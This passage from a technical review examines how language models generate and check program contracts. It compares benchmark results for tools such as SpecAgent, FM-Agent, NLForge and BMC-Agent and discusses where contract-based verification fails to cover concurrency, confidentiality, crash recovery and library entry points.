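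After a successful proof, the critique agent looks for weak postconditions and overly strict preconditions. It can run the determinacy probe on a contract and receives any counterexample the verifier finds. If the contracts are strong enough, SpecAgent stops. Otherwise, the critique agent sends problems within one function back to the generation agent and problems that involve several functions back to the planning agent. An ordinary program controls the sequence and allows at most ten agent calls, each of which may include many steps.

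### Precision, recall and complete proofs

Ma and colleagues tested SpecAgent on the same 50 programs as SpecSyn. With the August 2026 version of DeepSeek-V4, SpecAgent reached 96.82% precision and 88.95% recall.

| System and model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| SpecAgent, DeepSeek-V4 | 96.82% | 88.95% |
| SpecAgent, GPT-5 | 96.10% | 82.77% |
| Codex, DeepSeek-V4 | 91.69% | 82.42% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.14% | 82.39% |
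| Codex, GPT-5 | 87.90% | 68.05% |
| SpecSyn, DeepSeek-V4 | 84.07% | 61.61% |
| SpecSyn, GPT-5 | 96.68% | 75.91% |

SpecAgent's specialised workflow led Codex in recall by almost 15 percentage points with GPT-5 and by 6.5 with DeepSeek-V4. The smaller lead with DeepSeek-V4 suggests that a newer model can do more of the planning and repair by itself, although two models are too few to establish a trend. Ma and colleagues didn't run SpecAgent with GPT-5.6 Sol. With DeepSeek-V4, SpecAgent took 28 minutes and cost $0.62 per program, similar to Codex's 29 minutes and $0.71. SpecSyn took almost three hours.

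To find out which agents help, Ma and colleagues added them one at a time. Each cell gives precision and then recall.

| Agents in use | DeepSeek-V4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 89.78% / 80.93% | 88.66% / 72.14% |
| With planning | 90.19% / 83.99% | 87.51% / 71.51% |
| With planning and repair | 94.79% / 82.08% | 94.34% / 76.21% |
| All four | 96.82% / 88.95% | 96.10% / 82.77% |

Planning made little difference for GPT-5. Repair raised the precision of both models but slightly lowered DeepSeek-V4's recall. The critique agent then raised each model's recall by between six and seven points. These results don't isolate the benefit of reopening earlier contracts, which was the reason for building the system. Measuring that benefit would require a version whose repair agent could edit only the function whose proof failed.

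Despite the high precision, many runs ended without a complete proof. A run passes SpecAgent's verification gate only if Frama-C accepts all its annotations. After two agent calls, 36% of runs had passed, and after six, 62% had. The share then stayed between 60% and 64% up to the limit of ten calls, so more calls of the same kind would probably not help much.

Precision can be 97% at this pass rate because a program has about 90 generated annotations and does not pass if even one fails. The way precision is measured also contributes to the gap. In the SpecSyn paper, the researchers insert each generated clause into a copy of the program that already contains the reference annotations, and count the clause as correct if Frama-C accepts the result. A clause may therefore count as correct even if SpecAgent's own invariants and callee contracts are too weak to prove it. The pass rate is more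 relevant for a user who needs a proof of the whole program.

The recall figures may be too high. To decide whether the generated clauses cover a reference clause, the researchers' script joins the two sides with "if and only if" and runs Frama-C to prove the equivalence. If Frama-C checks the equivalence as an annotation on the code, the proof can succeed whenever both sides are true of that code. In `id`, for example, `\result == x` and `x >= 0 ==> \result >= 0` both hold when the function returns, so the weak clause would count as equivalent to the complete one. Neither paper explains whether the script prevents this. A test with target properties avoids the problem, because a weak contract isn't enough to prove a property that needs a stronger one.

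### Runtime safety and correct results

In such a test, SpecAgent proved 604 of 811 targets, compared with 523 for Codex.

| Programs | Targets | SpecAgent | Codex | SpecSyn | Preguss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X509-parser, a certificate parser (1,199 lines) | 140 | 140 | 113 | 126 | 125 |
| Contiki, an encryption module (544 lines) | 163 | 137 | 105 | 105 | 103 |
| Atomthreads, the kernel of a scheduler (1,451 lines) | 239 | 109 | 99 | 99 | 109 |
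| SV-COMP, short competition programs (28 lines on average) | 269 | 218 | 206 | 138 | 88 |
| Total | 811 | 604 | 523 | 468 | 425 |

The paper doesn't name the models that produced these results. All of Preguss's results and three of SpecSyn's four are identical to those in the April paper, and Ma and colleagues say they reused that paper's GPT-5 results for the older systems. Codex's results are higher than in April, with the largest increase on SV-COMP, from 121 to 206. SpecAgent and Codex may therefore have used a newer model than the other two systems, which would exaggerate SpecAgent's lead over SpecSyn and Preguss.

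The SV-COMP programs contain few function calls, so they mainly test loop invariants. On the other three programs, where contracts depend on one another, SpecAgent proved 386 of 542 targets and Preguss 337. They tied at 109 of 239 on Atomthreads, so the ability to reopen contracts gave SpecAgent no advantage there, even though Atomthreads is the largest of the programs. Some of the 130 remaining assertions may be impossible to prove because the code can fail, but the paper doesn't analyse them.

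The perfect score on X509-parser was for code that people had already proved free of runtime errors, so all the targets were provable. Their annotations are public, and Ma and colleagues acknowledged in the SpecSyn paper that models may have seen them in training. Contiki's module also has a human proof, but its annotations are not public. Atomthreads, where SpecAgent did worst, had apparently never been verified with Frama-C before Preguss.

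In all three repositories, the targets require only the absence of runtime errors. A proof establishes, for example, that an array access stays within the array or that an addition doesn't overflow, if callers meet the preconditions. It doesn't establish that the encryption module produces the right output, that the scheduler runs the right thread, or that the parser accepts the right certificates, since a parser that immediately rejected every certificate would also meet these requirements.

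Proving correct behaviour usually requires a more detailed callee contract than proving safety. A contract stating that a returned index lies between 0 and n − 1 may be enough to prove that the caller's array access is safe, but proving that a search works requires the contract to state that the index is the position of the key. The April test of SpecSyn included 608 targets about correct behaviour, but Ma and colleagues left them out of SpecAgent's test. Their evidence that SpecAgent captures correct behaviour in connected functions is therefore mostly its recall on the 50 programs.

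## Contracts in real repositories and very large programs

Most of the code in the previous sections came from exercises, small benchmarks or real programs of at most a few thousand lines. A method in a working repository often relies on classes and libraries defined elsewhere, and many systems that people want to verify have hundreds of thousands of lines. Several groups have now generated contracts for such code. The number of functions that received a contract and the way the researchers checked the contracts matter more in judging these results than the size of the program, which is a poor measure by itself.

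### Methods from 121 projects

*POSTCONDBENCH*, the postcondition benchmark from May 2026, contains 210 Python and 210 Java methods from 121 open-source projects. The methods average about 30 lines, more than twice as long as the programs in SpecGen's benchmark. A model writes only postconditions, in JML for Java and a similar notation, icontract, for Python. The benchmark checks them while the project's own tests run, so it needs no verifier or loop invariants.

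A set of postconditions is correct if it holds in every test of the original method. A correct set is complete if it also fails on every mutant of the method. Each method has 24 mutants on average. Fixed rules produced some of the mutants and GPT-4o-mini wrote the others. The researchers kept only mutants that the project's tests catch, which excludes the harmless ones that make other mutation scores hard to interpret.

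The table shows results for a single attempt with three kinds of input. Each cell gives the percentage of correct sets, then the percentage of complete ones.

| Model | Code only | Comments only | Code and comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49.3 / 29.0 | 43.4 / 17.7 | 52.0 / 29.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.5 / 23.4 | 59.3 / 15.0 | 65.0 / 23.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22.4 / 10.5 | 18.0 / 6.2 | 23.9 / 11.6 |

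GPT-5 wrote complete sets most often, but still at most 17% of the time in Python and 43% in Java. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote correct sets more often than GPT-5 but complete ones less often. Averaged over the three kinds of input, about half of GPT-5's correct sets were complete, compared with a third of Claude's. More attempts help, but even with five, GPT-5 wrote at least one correct set for 80.2% of the methods and at least one complete set for only 44.6%. Both models date from the second half of 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

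Comments add almost nothing once the model has the code, partly because of how the benchmark scores postconditions. It treats the original method's behaviour as correct, including any bugs, so the code contains everything the model needs. Comments could matter much more if the benchmark scored postconditions against what the method was meant to do.

Methods that use other parts of their repository were harder than methods that need only the standard library. With code as its only input, GPT-5 wrote complete sets for 13.5% of the dependent methods in Python and 21.0% of the standalone ones. In Java, the rates were 38.5% and 60.0%. The model received the file that contained the method but no other files, so it often had to guess what a class defined in another file does. The gap might be smaller for an agent that can open those files.

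Claude also produced complete sets from code less often as methods got longer. The rate was 38.8% for methods under 20 lines, 20.6% for those of 20 to 39 lines, and 7.6% for longer ones. Some of this drop may come from the strict definition of completeness, because a set fails if it misses a single mutant, and longer methods have more places for mutations.

### What the postconditions leave out

The researchers examined 50 cases in which a correct set of postconditions from GPT-5 or Claude failed to reject a mutant. In 78% of them, the postconditions constrained the return value too loosely. In 16%, they failed to check a change to an object's state, for example when a method sets several fields and the postconditions check all but one. In the remaining 6%, the postcondition crashed on the mutant's result, for example by reading a field of an object that didn't exist. The benchmark doesn't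 count a crash as a rejection.

The missing information was often simple, and about a third of the cases involved a plain value such as a number. For example, one Python function computes the distance between two vectors. Claude's postconditions required the result to be a floating-point number, to be at least 0, and to be 0 exactly when the vectors are equal. These conditions are correct, but many wrong formulas also meet them, and they failed to catch a mutant that started the sum of squares at 1 instead of 0. GPT-5's complete set added that the result must equal the square root of the sum of squared differences. The code computes the distance the same way, so the complete set is close to a transcription of the code.

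In a sample of 50 incorrect sets, 54% misused the notation. A common mistake in Java was to use `\old(e)`, which stands for the value that the expression `e` had before the call, with variables that exist only in the postcondition and so had no value at that time. In another 34%, the postcondition required something that neither the code nor the comment supports. For instance, a comment said that a function removes repeated and trailing underscores, but Claude also required that the result not begin with an underscore.

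Adding a short guide to the notation to the prompt raised GPT-5's share of correct sets from 52.0% to 76.7% and its share of complete ones from 29.8% to 40.0%. With the same input, Claude's share of correct sets rose from 65.0% to 81.4%, but its share of complete ones rose only from 23.7% to 28.3%. Knowing the syntax better therefore fixes many wrong postconditions but helps less with weak ones.

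Showing the model the mutants seems to help more. To build the benchmark, the researchers asked GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, to draft reference postconditions, and let it see each mutant and search the whole repository. Its drafts were complete for 135 of 297 Python methods (45%) and 141 of 234 Java methods (60%), even though these samples still included methods that the researchers later removed as too hard to specify. GPT-5-mini had an unfair advantage because it was scored on the same mutants it saw. Still, a model could evidently write many of the missing clauses once it was shown which wrong behaviour to exclude.

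The researchers removed 29% of the sampled Python methods and 10% of the Java ones because these methods were impractical to specify with postconditions of this kind. Some return an iterator, which a postcondition can't inspect without using it up. Others start parallel processes or make random choices. Some mainly print to a log or send an email, which leaves no result in the program's memory. A few were so complicated that the experts failed to write a complete set of postconditions. The benchmark also excludes methods that throw exceptions in normal use. Ordinary repositories contain all of these, so the scores probably overstate how much of a whole repository GPT-5 could specify.

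### Running on millions of lines

Fun2spec, a tool presented at a software-engineering conference in July 2026, generates contracts for industrial C++ codebases with many millions of lines. Its developers report 85% accuracy and say that it finds the strongest contract 60% of the time. Both figures are shares of the functions it tried, so they don't measure how much of a codebase it has specified.

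Suresh and colleagues, two of whom worked on Fun2spec, describe Fun2spec as generating only postconditions, which it checks against a project's existing unit tests. A contract counts as accurate if no test contradicted it. Their own system extends Fun2spec with preconditions and uses the same two open-source C++ repositories, a library collection and a message queue, which together have over four million lines. The evaluation covered public functions with both documentation and unit tests, 651 in one repository and 508 in the other. Most had between 5 and 14 lines. Even if they averaged 20 lines, the 1,159 functions would make up about 0.6% of the code.

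These functions are probably also easier than the rest. The model can learn a function's purpose from its documentation, and a function with its own unit test can usually run outside the larger program. The evaluation did not include internal functions, which depend more on state set up by their callers.

With its best model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, the newer system produced passing contracts for 85.9% of the functions in the library and 77.7% of those in the message queue. Nearly all the other contracts failed to compile. But 5.8% of the passing contracts in the library and 16.9% of those in the message queue were trivial, meaning equivalent to `true`. Without them, the rates fall to about 81% and 65%. Claude Opus 4.6, working through the general coding agent Claude Code, produced passing contracts for 81.5% of the library functions and 66.7% of the message queue functions, or about 67% and 59%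 without the trivial ones.

Unit tests alone miss some false contracts. Suresh and colleagues added automatically generated inputs, which refuted 8.0% of the message queue contracts that had passed the original tests. For the library, which probably has more thorough tests, the added inputs refuted 0.4%. Fun2spec had no such step, so a similar share of its contracts counted as accurate may be false.

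The 60% is harder to interpret. If it refers to all functions, a quarter of them received a contract that was accurate but not the strongest. If it refers only to accurate contracts, about half of all functions received the strongest contract. Suresh and colleagues know of no algorithm that can decide whether a contract is the strongest possible, so people presumably made that judgement. The work on *DafnyCert* showed that contracts people or benchmarks label strong often are not.

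Two contracts from the library both passed every test, but they show how widely the strength of the guarantees varies. One function searches a list of time-zone records for a given descriptor. Under its contract, a true result means that some record has the descriptor and a false result means that none does, which is everything a caller needs. Another function formats a log message into a buffer and returns the message's length or −1. Its postcondition requires only that the result is −1 or that the first positions of the buffer, up to the returned length, hold some value. A function that wrote nothing and returned 0 would satisfy it.

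### Contracts in ordinary language

FM-Agent derives contracts mainly from a function's callers. Ding and colleagues ran it on four systems that coding agents had written, and it covered every function.

| System | Lines | Functions | New bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCC, a C compiler | 143,000 | 4,957 | 339 |
| VibeTensor, a deep-learning framework | 108,000 | 3,031 | 141 |
| VibeOS, an operating-system kernel | 15,000 | 452 | 23 |
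| Bespoke OLAP, a database query engine | 11,000 | 109 | 19 |
| Total | 277,000 | 8,549 | 522 |

The contracts are in English, so no existing verifier can check them. Instead, a language model works through each function step by step, as in Hoare logic. It starts from the precondition, describes what must be true after a small block of code, and starts the next block from that description. At each return, it checks whether the description implies the postcondition. If the description doesn't, FM-Agent records a possible bug. In the compiler's `from_keyword` function, the check fails at the faulty shortcut because a word's first character doesn't prove that the word isn't a keyword.

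For a loop, the model first guesses what is true after the loop ends and then looks for an invariant that supports the guess. If it finds none, it tries another guess. Ding and colleagues chose this order because they found that models describe a loop's result more easily than its invariant. FM-Agent can also use an SMT solver when a condition is precise enough to translate into a formula.

As evidence that a model can do such reasoning, Ding and colleagues asked Claude Code to predict the outputs of functions from a Rust benchmark on random inputs. It was right in 438 of 444 cases (98.6%). But predicting the output for one input is easier than describing what holds for every permitted input, which FM-Agent requires. Errors can also accumulate along a path. If each block had an independent 1.4% chance of an error, a path with ten blocks would contain at least one error about 13% of the time.

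When FM-Agent checks a caller, it assumes that each callee does what that caller expects. It checks the callee against a different text, in which a model has merged the expectations of all its callers. An ordinary verifier uses the same contract for both checks, so the separate proofs together prove the program correct. FM-Agent's checks combine in this way only if the merged text preserves every caller's expectation, and it relies on the model alone to ensure this.

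### What 522 bugs show

Before FM-Agent reports a possible bug, a model writes an input for the whole system that should trigger it, such as a C program for the compiler, and runs it. After ten failed attempts, FM-Agent drops the report. For the compiler and the query engine, it can compare the result with that of an established program such as GCC or DuckDB. For a system without such a counterpart, it compares the result with the generated contracts, so a wrong contract could make correct behaviour look like a bug.

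Many of the bugs were serious. In the compiler, 111 bugs caused incorrect intermediate code and 14 made compilation crash or hang. In the kernel, a network test failed immediately whenever its time limit was below 10 milliseconds, because an integer division rounded the number of attempts down to zero. Developers had already tested three of the four systems extensively, two of them by comparing their results with those of an established program. The run took about two days and 3.4 billion tokens with Claude Sonnet 4.6, or roughly 400,000 tokens per function.

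This is good evidence that generated contracts can guide a search for bugs through a large codebase, but much weaker evidence that the contracts themselves are correct or complete. Ding and colleagues did not measure how many were, and a vague or partly wrong contract can still lead a model to a real bug. They also don't report how many possible bugs the testing stage discarded, or how many bugs FM-Agent missed. They acknowledge that FM-Agent is not sound, so a function that passes its check may still be wrong. It also handles only sequential code, which leaves out the interactions between threads that cause some of the hardest bugs in an operating system or a machine-learning framework.

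To test where the gain comes from, FM-Agent was compared with a simpler version of itself on the C compiler. The full system found 339 bugs and the simpler version found 57. The simpler version wrote each contract from the function's own code and, instead of reasoning block by block, just asked the model whether the code satisfied the contract. Since both parts changed at once, the gain can't be credited to either alone. Two more runs, each changing only one part, would have separated their effects. The full system presumably also used more tokens, and a model that searched for bugs with the same number of tokens might have found many of them without any contracts.

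### Summaries compared with one long prompt

*Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (Li and Song, May 2026) tests more directly whether dividing a program into functions with natural-language contracts helps. Its tool, NLForge, looks for memory errors, leaks and integer overflows in C programs, working from callees to callers. For each function, a model writes short summaries of what the function allocates, frees and initialises, and of what it requires from callers, for example that a pointer `p` has not been freed. When the model checks a caller, it gets these summaries instead of the callees' code. As in FM-Agent, only the model checks whether the code meets its contracts.

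For comparison, Li and Song gave the same models the whole program in a single prompt and asked for the same verdict. The roughly 2,550 tasks came from SV-COMP, the software-verification competition, and about half contained a bug. The table adds up the results for the study's three groups of programs.

| Model | False alarms, one prompt | False alarms, summaries | Missed bugs, one prompt | Missed bugs, summaries |
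|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 267 | 307 | 18 | 6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, compressed | 106 | 277 | 218 | 97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 490 | 364 | 65 | 113 |

Summaries led to fewer false alarms but more missed bugs for Gemini, and the reverse for Claude and Qwen. Li and Song conclude, with qualifications, that natural-language contracts can support this kind of verification, and they emphasise that the models together missed fewer bugs. However, the total number of wrong verdicts rose from 285 to 313 for Claude and from 324 to 374 for Qwen, and fell only for Gemini, from 555 to 477. The summaries mainly made Claude and Qwen more likely to report bugs, which may suit someone who most wants to avoid missing them.

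The effect also depended on the type of program. Claude's false alarms nearly doubled, from 110 to 206, on programs with linked lists and similar structures. A short summary of such a program may easily omit which pointers share memory, although the study doesn't isolate the cause. The benefit was clearest on about 107 programs with complex control flow, many of them from device drivers and the encryption library OpenSSL. Wrong verdicts there fell from 9 to 5 for Claude, from 45 to 10 for Qwen and from 42 to 27 for Gemini. This group is the most realistic of the three, but also the smallest.

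The comparison required every program to fit into one prompt, so the study doesn't test composition on larger programs, where it is most needed.

Li and Song also compared NLForge with conventional verifiers on a slightly larger set of 2,786 tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, NLForge missed four bugs and raised 354 false alarms. CPAchecker, one of the best tools in the competition, made no mistakes but answered "unknown" 247 times. NLForge never answered "unknown", so its users can't tell which of its verdicts are guesses.

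### Checking inferred contracts with a solver

*Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes BMC-Agent, a system that keeps the inferred contracts but gives them to a bounded model checker. Such a tool translates a function into a formula that covers every permitted input, but follows each loop only up to a fixed number of passes. For C, BMC-Agent mainly uses CBMC. A language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5 or 4.6) writes the contracts in a formal notation, using a function's body and some of its calls. It also chooses the loop limits and the kinds of error to look for.

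One of their examples reads a 32-bit number from memory, one byte at a time:

```c
uint32_t read_u32(const uint8_t *p) {
    uint32_t a = p[0], b = p[1], c = p[2], d = p[3];
    return a | b << 8 | c << 16 | d << 24;
}
```

The model first proposes the precondition that `p` is not null. CBMC finds a counterexample in which `p` points to fewer than four bytes, so reading `p[3]` goes past the end. BMC-Agent then checks whether any caller can pass such a pointer, and none can, because the callers check the length of their data first. The model therefore strengthens the precondition to require four readable bytes, and CBMC proves that the function is safe under it. When CBMC later checks a caller, it uses this contract in place of the function's body.

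This procedure can hide real bugs, because a stronger precondition can remove any counterexample, including one that reveals a bug. If a caller did pass `read_u32` a buffer shorter than four bytes, requiring four bytes would make the error disappear from the check of that function. BMC-Agent therefore uses the solver to check whether any known caller can violate the new clause, and rejects the clause if one can. In a run on 600 functions of VibeOS, it rejected 95 proposed clauses in 611 rounds of refinement. The solver can't check callers outside the program, which matters for a public library function.

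BMC-Agent runs further checks on the counterexamples that survive. It replaces the callees' contracts with their real code, traces the inputs back through the callers, and tries to reproduce the failure in a compiled program. A language model then judges whether the situation could occur in the deployed system, so part of the result still depends on the model. The system also uses this judgement to choose which contracts to repair. On 47 functions in which the full system had found 11 confirmed bugs, it found seven without the compiled test and only one without the model's judgement.

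### Two systems on the same kernel

Sun and colleagues, who built BMC-Agent, also ran FM-Agent on VibeOS and reviewed both systems' reports by hand, counting only bugs that someone could reach in practice. They confirmed 20 of the 120 possible bugs FM-Agent reported and 21 of the 43 BMC-Agent reported. FM-Agent's 120 reports apparently come from before its testing stage, since Sun and colleagues note that its released code has no equivalent to their own tests on the target. The comparison is therefore unfair to FM-Agent as a finished tool, but it gives a rough idea of its reasoning stage, where five in six reports did not meet the reviewers' standard.

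The two systems found mostly different bugs. FM-Agent found bugs in 20 functions and BMC-Agent in 13, with four functions in common. Six of the bugs FM-Agent found broke a function's documented behaviour, such as a sound driver that reported success after failing halfway through. BMC-Agent found none of this kind, because it mostly checks for memory errors and overflow. BMC-Agent did better than FM-Agent on code that reads untrusted data, such as program files.

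The overlap between the two systems is the best available evidence of how much FM-Agent misses. Of the 13 functions in which BMC-Agent found a bug, FM-Agent had a confirmed report on only four. If the systems found bugs independently, this overlap would suggest about 65 faulty functions in total (20 × 13 / 4), more than twice the 29 they found together. The true number may be lower because they look for different kinds of bug, but neither system came close to finding them all on its own.

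BMC-Agent has also found bugs in widely used, human-written software. By 23 November 2026, Linux maintainers had accepted 14 of the 42 fixes that Sun and colleagues had submitted. Several fixes concerned drivers that switched off a device's clock even when suspending the device had failed. The researchers confirmed another 68 defects in 11 other projects, including 32 in the boot program U-Boot.

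BMC-Agent's advantage in finding bugs in real code seems to come from how it uses contracts rather than from writing better ones. Sun and colleagues ran BMC-Agent and two older systems, AutoSpec and SpecGen, with Claude Sonnet 4.6. AutoSpec succeeded on 219 of its 251 C programs, compared with 209 for BMC-Agent. SpecGen succeeded on 116 of its 120 Java programs, compared with 112 for BMC-Agent. On 29 Linux driver programs known to contain a reachable error, CBMC alone found the error in 10, while BMC-Agent, using the same CBMC, found it in 18.

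For many functions, including some that decode certificates in OpenSSL, BMC-Agent found no counterexample and reported them as "verified clean". This is stronger evidence than FM-Agent or NLForge can provide, because a solver has examined every permitted input within the limits. But the verdict covers only the errors that the model selected for checking, and loops only up to a set number of passes. It also assumes that the inferred precondition holds whenever the function is called, and Sun and colleagues don't report a program for which BMC-Agent showed that every caller and callee follows the contracts.

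## Whether success on functions shows capability on complete systems

Contracts let people build a large proof out of small ones. A tool that can write a good contract for any single function therefore seems able to specify a program of any size by going through its functions one at a time. Theorem's *lf-lean* makes a similar inference about the company's own method: "what works on simple codebases extends to arbitrarily complex ones". Theorem's task is more favourable to this inference, because its models translate programs from Rocq into Lean, and the original program already determines what a correct translation must do.

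For contracts, the inference is valid under three conditions:

- A verifier has proved that every function satisfies its contract, using only the contracts of its callees.
- Every contract is strong enough for the callers' proofs to succeed.
- The contracts together imply the property that the whole system should have.

Let C₁ to Cₙ be the proved contracts, S the system property, and E the assumptions about everything outside the program, such as the hardware. The last condition is then

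E ∧ C₁ ∧ … ∧ Cₙ ⇒ S

Nothing here limits n, because each proof still involves only one function and the contracts of its callees. The results in earlier sections mainly show how often models write contracts that are correct and strong. They are little evidence of whether a model could find S, because in every test that had target properties, people or analysis tools supplied them.

### Multiplying error rates

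A common objection to generalizing from functions to complete systems is that small error rates compound. If each clause is correct with probability p, independently of the others, a program with n clauses has no errors with probability pⁿ. Ma and colleagues report that after six agent calls, SpecAgent's contracts had 96.32% precision and programs averaged 90.7 clauses. By then 62% of the runs had passed the full verification gate, whereas independent errors would leave only about 3% of programs without a mistake (0.9632⁹⁰·⁷ ≈ 0.033).

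The average program had about 3.3 wrong clauses. If 62% of programs had none, the others had almost nine each, so the errors must cluster. The estimate of nine is rough because the precision script and the gate don't check clauses in quite the same way. Clustering is to be expected, because one weak contract can make several other clauses fail, and the repair agent clears many programs of errors completely.

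Multiplying the success rates for a program's parts can also overestimate success on the whole program. For DafnyComp, this gave a success rate more than four times the measured one. Scores on single clauses or functions are a poor basis for predicting success on a program, because the estimate can be too high or too low.

### Two correct deposits that lose money

Some failures remain even if every contract is perfect. Consider two functions that add money to the same account:

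```c
int balance;

/*@ requires 0 <= n <= INT_MAX - balance;
    assigns  balance;
    ensures  balance == \old(balance) + n; */
void deposit_cash(int n)     { int b = balance; balance = b + n; }

/*@ requires 0 <= n <= INT_MAX - balance;
    assigns  balance;
    ensures  balance == \old(balance) + n; */
void deposit_transfer(int n) { int b = balance; balance = b + n; }
```

A verifier can easily prove both contracts, and they are complete because they determine the final balance exactly. Suppose the balance is 100 and two threads run the functions at the same time, one depositing 50 in cash and the other depositing a transfer of 30.

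| Step | `deposit_cash(50)` | `deposit_transfer(30)` | `balance` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads 100 | | 100 |
| 2 | | reads 100 | 100 |
| 3 | | writes 130, returns | 130 |
| 4 | writes 150, returns | | 150 |

The balance should be 180, so the account has lost 30. But each function started with a balance of 100, and each postcondition was true when its function returned, because 130 is 100 + 30 and 150 is 100 + 50. Even a runtime check of both contracts would have reported no violation.

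The proofs assumed that nothing else changes `balance` between a function's two statements, as does Frama-C's WP, which checks the contracts in many of the systems described above. The bank needs the balance after all deposits have returned to equal the opening balance plus everything deposited. This property concerns both functions and every order in which their steps can occur.

To fix the program, a programmer would add a lock, which only one thread can hold at a time. The original contracts are then false, because another deposit may finish while a function waits for the lock. The proof needs a different kind of statement, attached to the lock instead of to either function. Suppose one thread handles all the cash and another handles all the transfers, and two extra variables, `cash` and `transfers`, record their totals for the proof. The statement is

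balance = opening balance + cash + transfers

and it must hold whenever no thread has the lock. The new contract of each function guarantees that its own total rises by n. After both deposits, the totals are 50 and 30, so the balance must be 180. A capable model might well find this statement, but it would have to look for a rule about shared data, which a tool that specifies one function at a time has no reason to do.

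### Secrets, crashes and fees

Confidentiality is harder to express in a contract because it involves comparing two runs. Let s ≈ t mean that two states of the system look the same to a particular user, although they may contain different secrets of other users. The system keeps those secrets if

s ≈ t ⇒ run(s) ≈ run(t)

for all s and t. An ordinary contract relates the start and end of a single run. Suppose a function's contract promises to return the number of any free disk block. Code that returned an even number when another user's account was overdrawn, and an odd one otherwise, could satisfy this contract and still leak information. A complete contract doesn't solve the problem by itself. A login function may have to return "unknown user" or "wrong password", exactly as its contract specifies, and so reveal who has an account. Someone has to decide which results may depend on which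 data, and then prove that the contracts respect the decision. For seL4, as He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, explain, the proofs of confidentiality and integrity were an extension of the earlier proof that the code behaves as specified.

Ordinary contracts also don't cover crash recovery, because a postcondition applies only when the function returns. Suppose a function moves 50 from one account to another on disk, writing the withdrawal first and then the deposit. If the power fails between the two writes, the money is lost, even though the function's contract may be complete and proved. The contract needs an additional clause, often called a crash condition, that holds at every point where the machine could stop. A recovery function must accept every state that satisfies this condition and restore either the old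 balances or the new ones. FSCQ, a verified file system from 2015, has contracts of this kind.

Other properties are specific to one product. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* gives an example from blockchain software, in which one component accepts transactions and another later executes them. The developers proved that every accepted transaction can still pay its fee at execution. If one could not, execution of the whole block would abort. A contract for either component alone could not guarantee this property. People chose it, and proving it for a model of the system took them four person-weeks in July 2025.

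### Functions that nothing in the program calls

A function's callers are evidence of what it should do, and the callers' proofs fail if its contract is too weak. A system's entry functions, such as a kernel's system calls or a library's public functions, have neither safeguard because their callers are other people's programs. A mistake in an entry function's contract can therefore go undetected even if every proof inside the system succeeds.

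OSS-Verify, a large project from October 2026, shows what can go wrong when one caller stands in for all of them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that in this collaboration with Theorem, Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project needs no new specification because it reuses each library's fuzz harnesses, small programs that call the library with random data to try to make it crash. For 239 harnesses, Claude wrote a proof in Rocq that the harness never crashes on any input smaller than 64 MB. The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs.

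Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, argue that such a proof covers only one way of using the library. Their example, from November 2026, is a function that reads the next part of a data stream:

```c
int h_read(handle_t *h, uint8_t *buf, size_t len) {
    if (h->pos >= h->cap) return 0;
    if (len > h->cap) len = h->cap;
    memcpy(buf, h->data + h->pos, len);
    h->pos += len;
    return (int)len;
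}
```

`cap` is the length of the stream and `pos` is the current position. The third line should limit `len` to the number of bytes left, `h->cap - h->pos`. The fuzz harness opens a stream, reads once and closes it. `pos` is 0 at that read, so the limit is right and the proof succeeds. But a program that makes two 40-byte reads from a 64-byte stream gets 16 bytes from beyond the end of the stream.

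A good function contract would have exposed this bug. If the precondition allows every `pos` from 0 to `cap`, the proof fails at `memcpy`. However, a tool that relies on callers for evidence would have only the harness to work from, and might write the precondition `h->pos == 0`. Both the function and its only caller satisfy that contract, so the proof would miss the bug.

Lim and colleagues propose replacing fuzz harnesses with "verification harnesses", which turn their input into a sequence of calls and skip any call that the library's rules forbid, such as reading from a closed stream. A proof about such a harness would cover many sequences of calls at once. Agents extracted the rules from code and documentation and built harnesses for 29 of the OSS-Verify libraries, and the researchers reviewed them. The new harnesses call 89.3% of a library's public functions on average, compared with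 22.1% for the fuzz harnesses. For the data-format library cJSON, the share rose from 6.5% to 100%.

These percentages measure how many functions appear in a harness, not how many ways of calling them the harness covers. Lim and colleagues describe a verification harness as covering every well-behaved program, but their example does not. It keeps at most one stream open, although they write elsewhere that several may exist at once. It also computes each read length as a remainder after division by 64, so it never requests a full 64 bytes, the one request the original fuzz harness makes. Because a harness is itself a specification, a proof that uses it can't show what the harness omits.

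Nobody has yet proved the new harnesses. The proofs will be harder than those in OSS-Verify because the prover can't follow a fixed sequence of calls. It needs an invariant for the library's state, such as `pos <= cap`, and a lemma for each function showing that calling it preserves the invariant. These lemmas would be much like function contracts.

### What a proof assumes about its surroundings

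The assumptions in E can fail even if everyone agrees on what the program should do. OSS-Verify relies on formal models of the RISC-V processor and Linux, and on the Rocq proof checker and the machine that runs it. The Linux model covers only single-threaded processes, so a bug like the lost deposit can't occur in the model. OSS-Verify proves properties of machine code, so its proofs about that binary don't assume a correct compiler. But the binary contains extra checks that turn memory errors into crashes. Most users run a version compiled for another processor without those checks, so they still depend on their own compiler.

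Outside testing of another verified program found two bugs, both beyond what the proofs covered. Ten agents had written lean-zip, an implementation of the zlib compression format, in Lean and proved it correct. One of the main theorems is that decompressing compressed data returns the original, for any data smaller than a gigabyte. In April 2026, the blogger kirancodes removed the theorems and documentation and had Claude attack the code (*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*). More than 105 million test runs found no memory errors in the verified code, but they did find an overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. When a program requested a buffer of nearly 2⁶⁴ bytes, an addition wrapped around and the runtime reserved only about 23 bytes. The other bug was in lean-zip's archive reader, which had no proofs. A 156-byte file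 with a stated content size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory.

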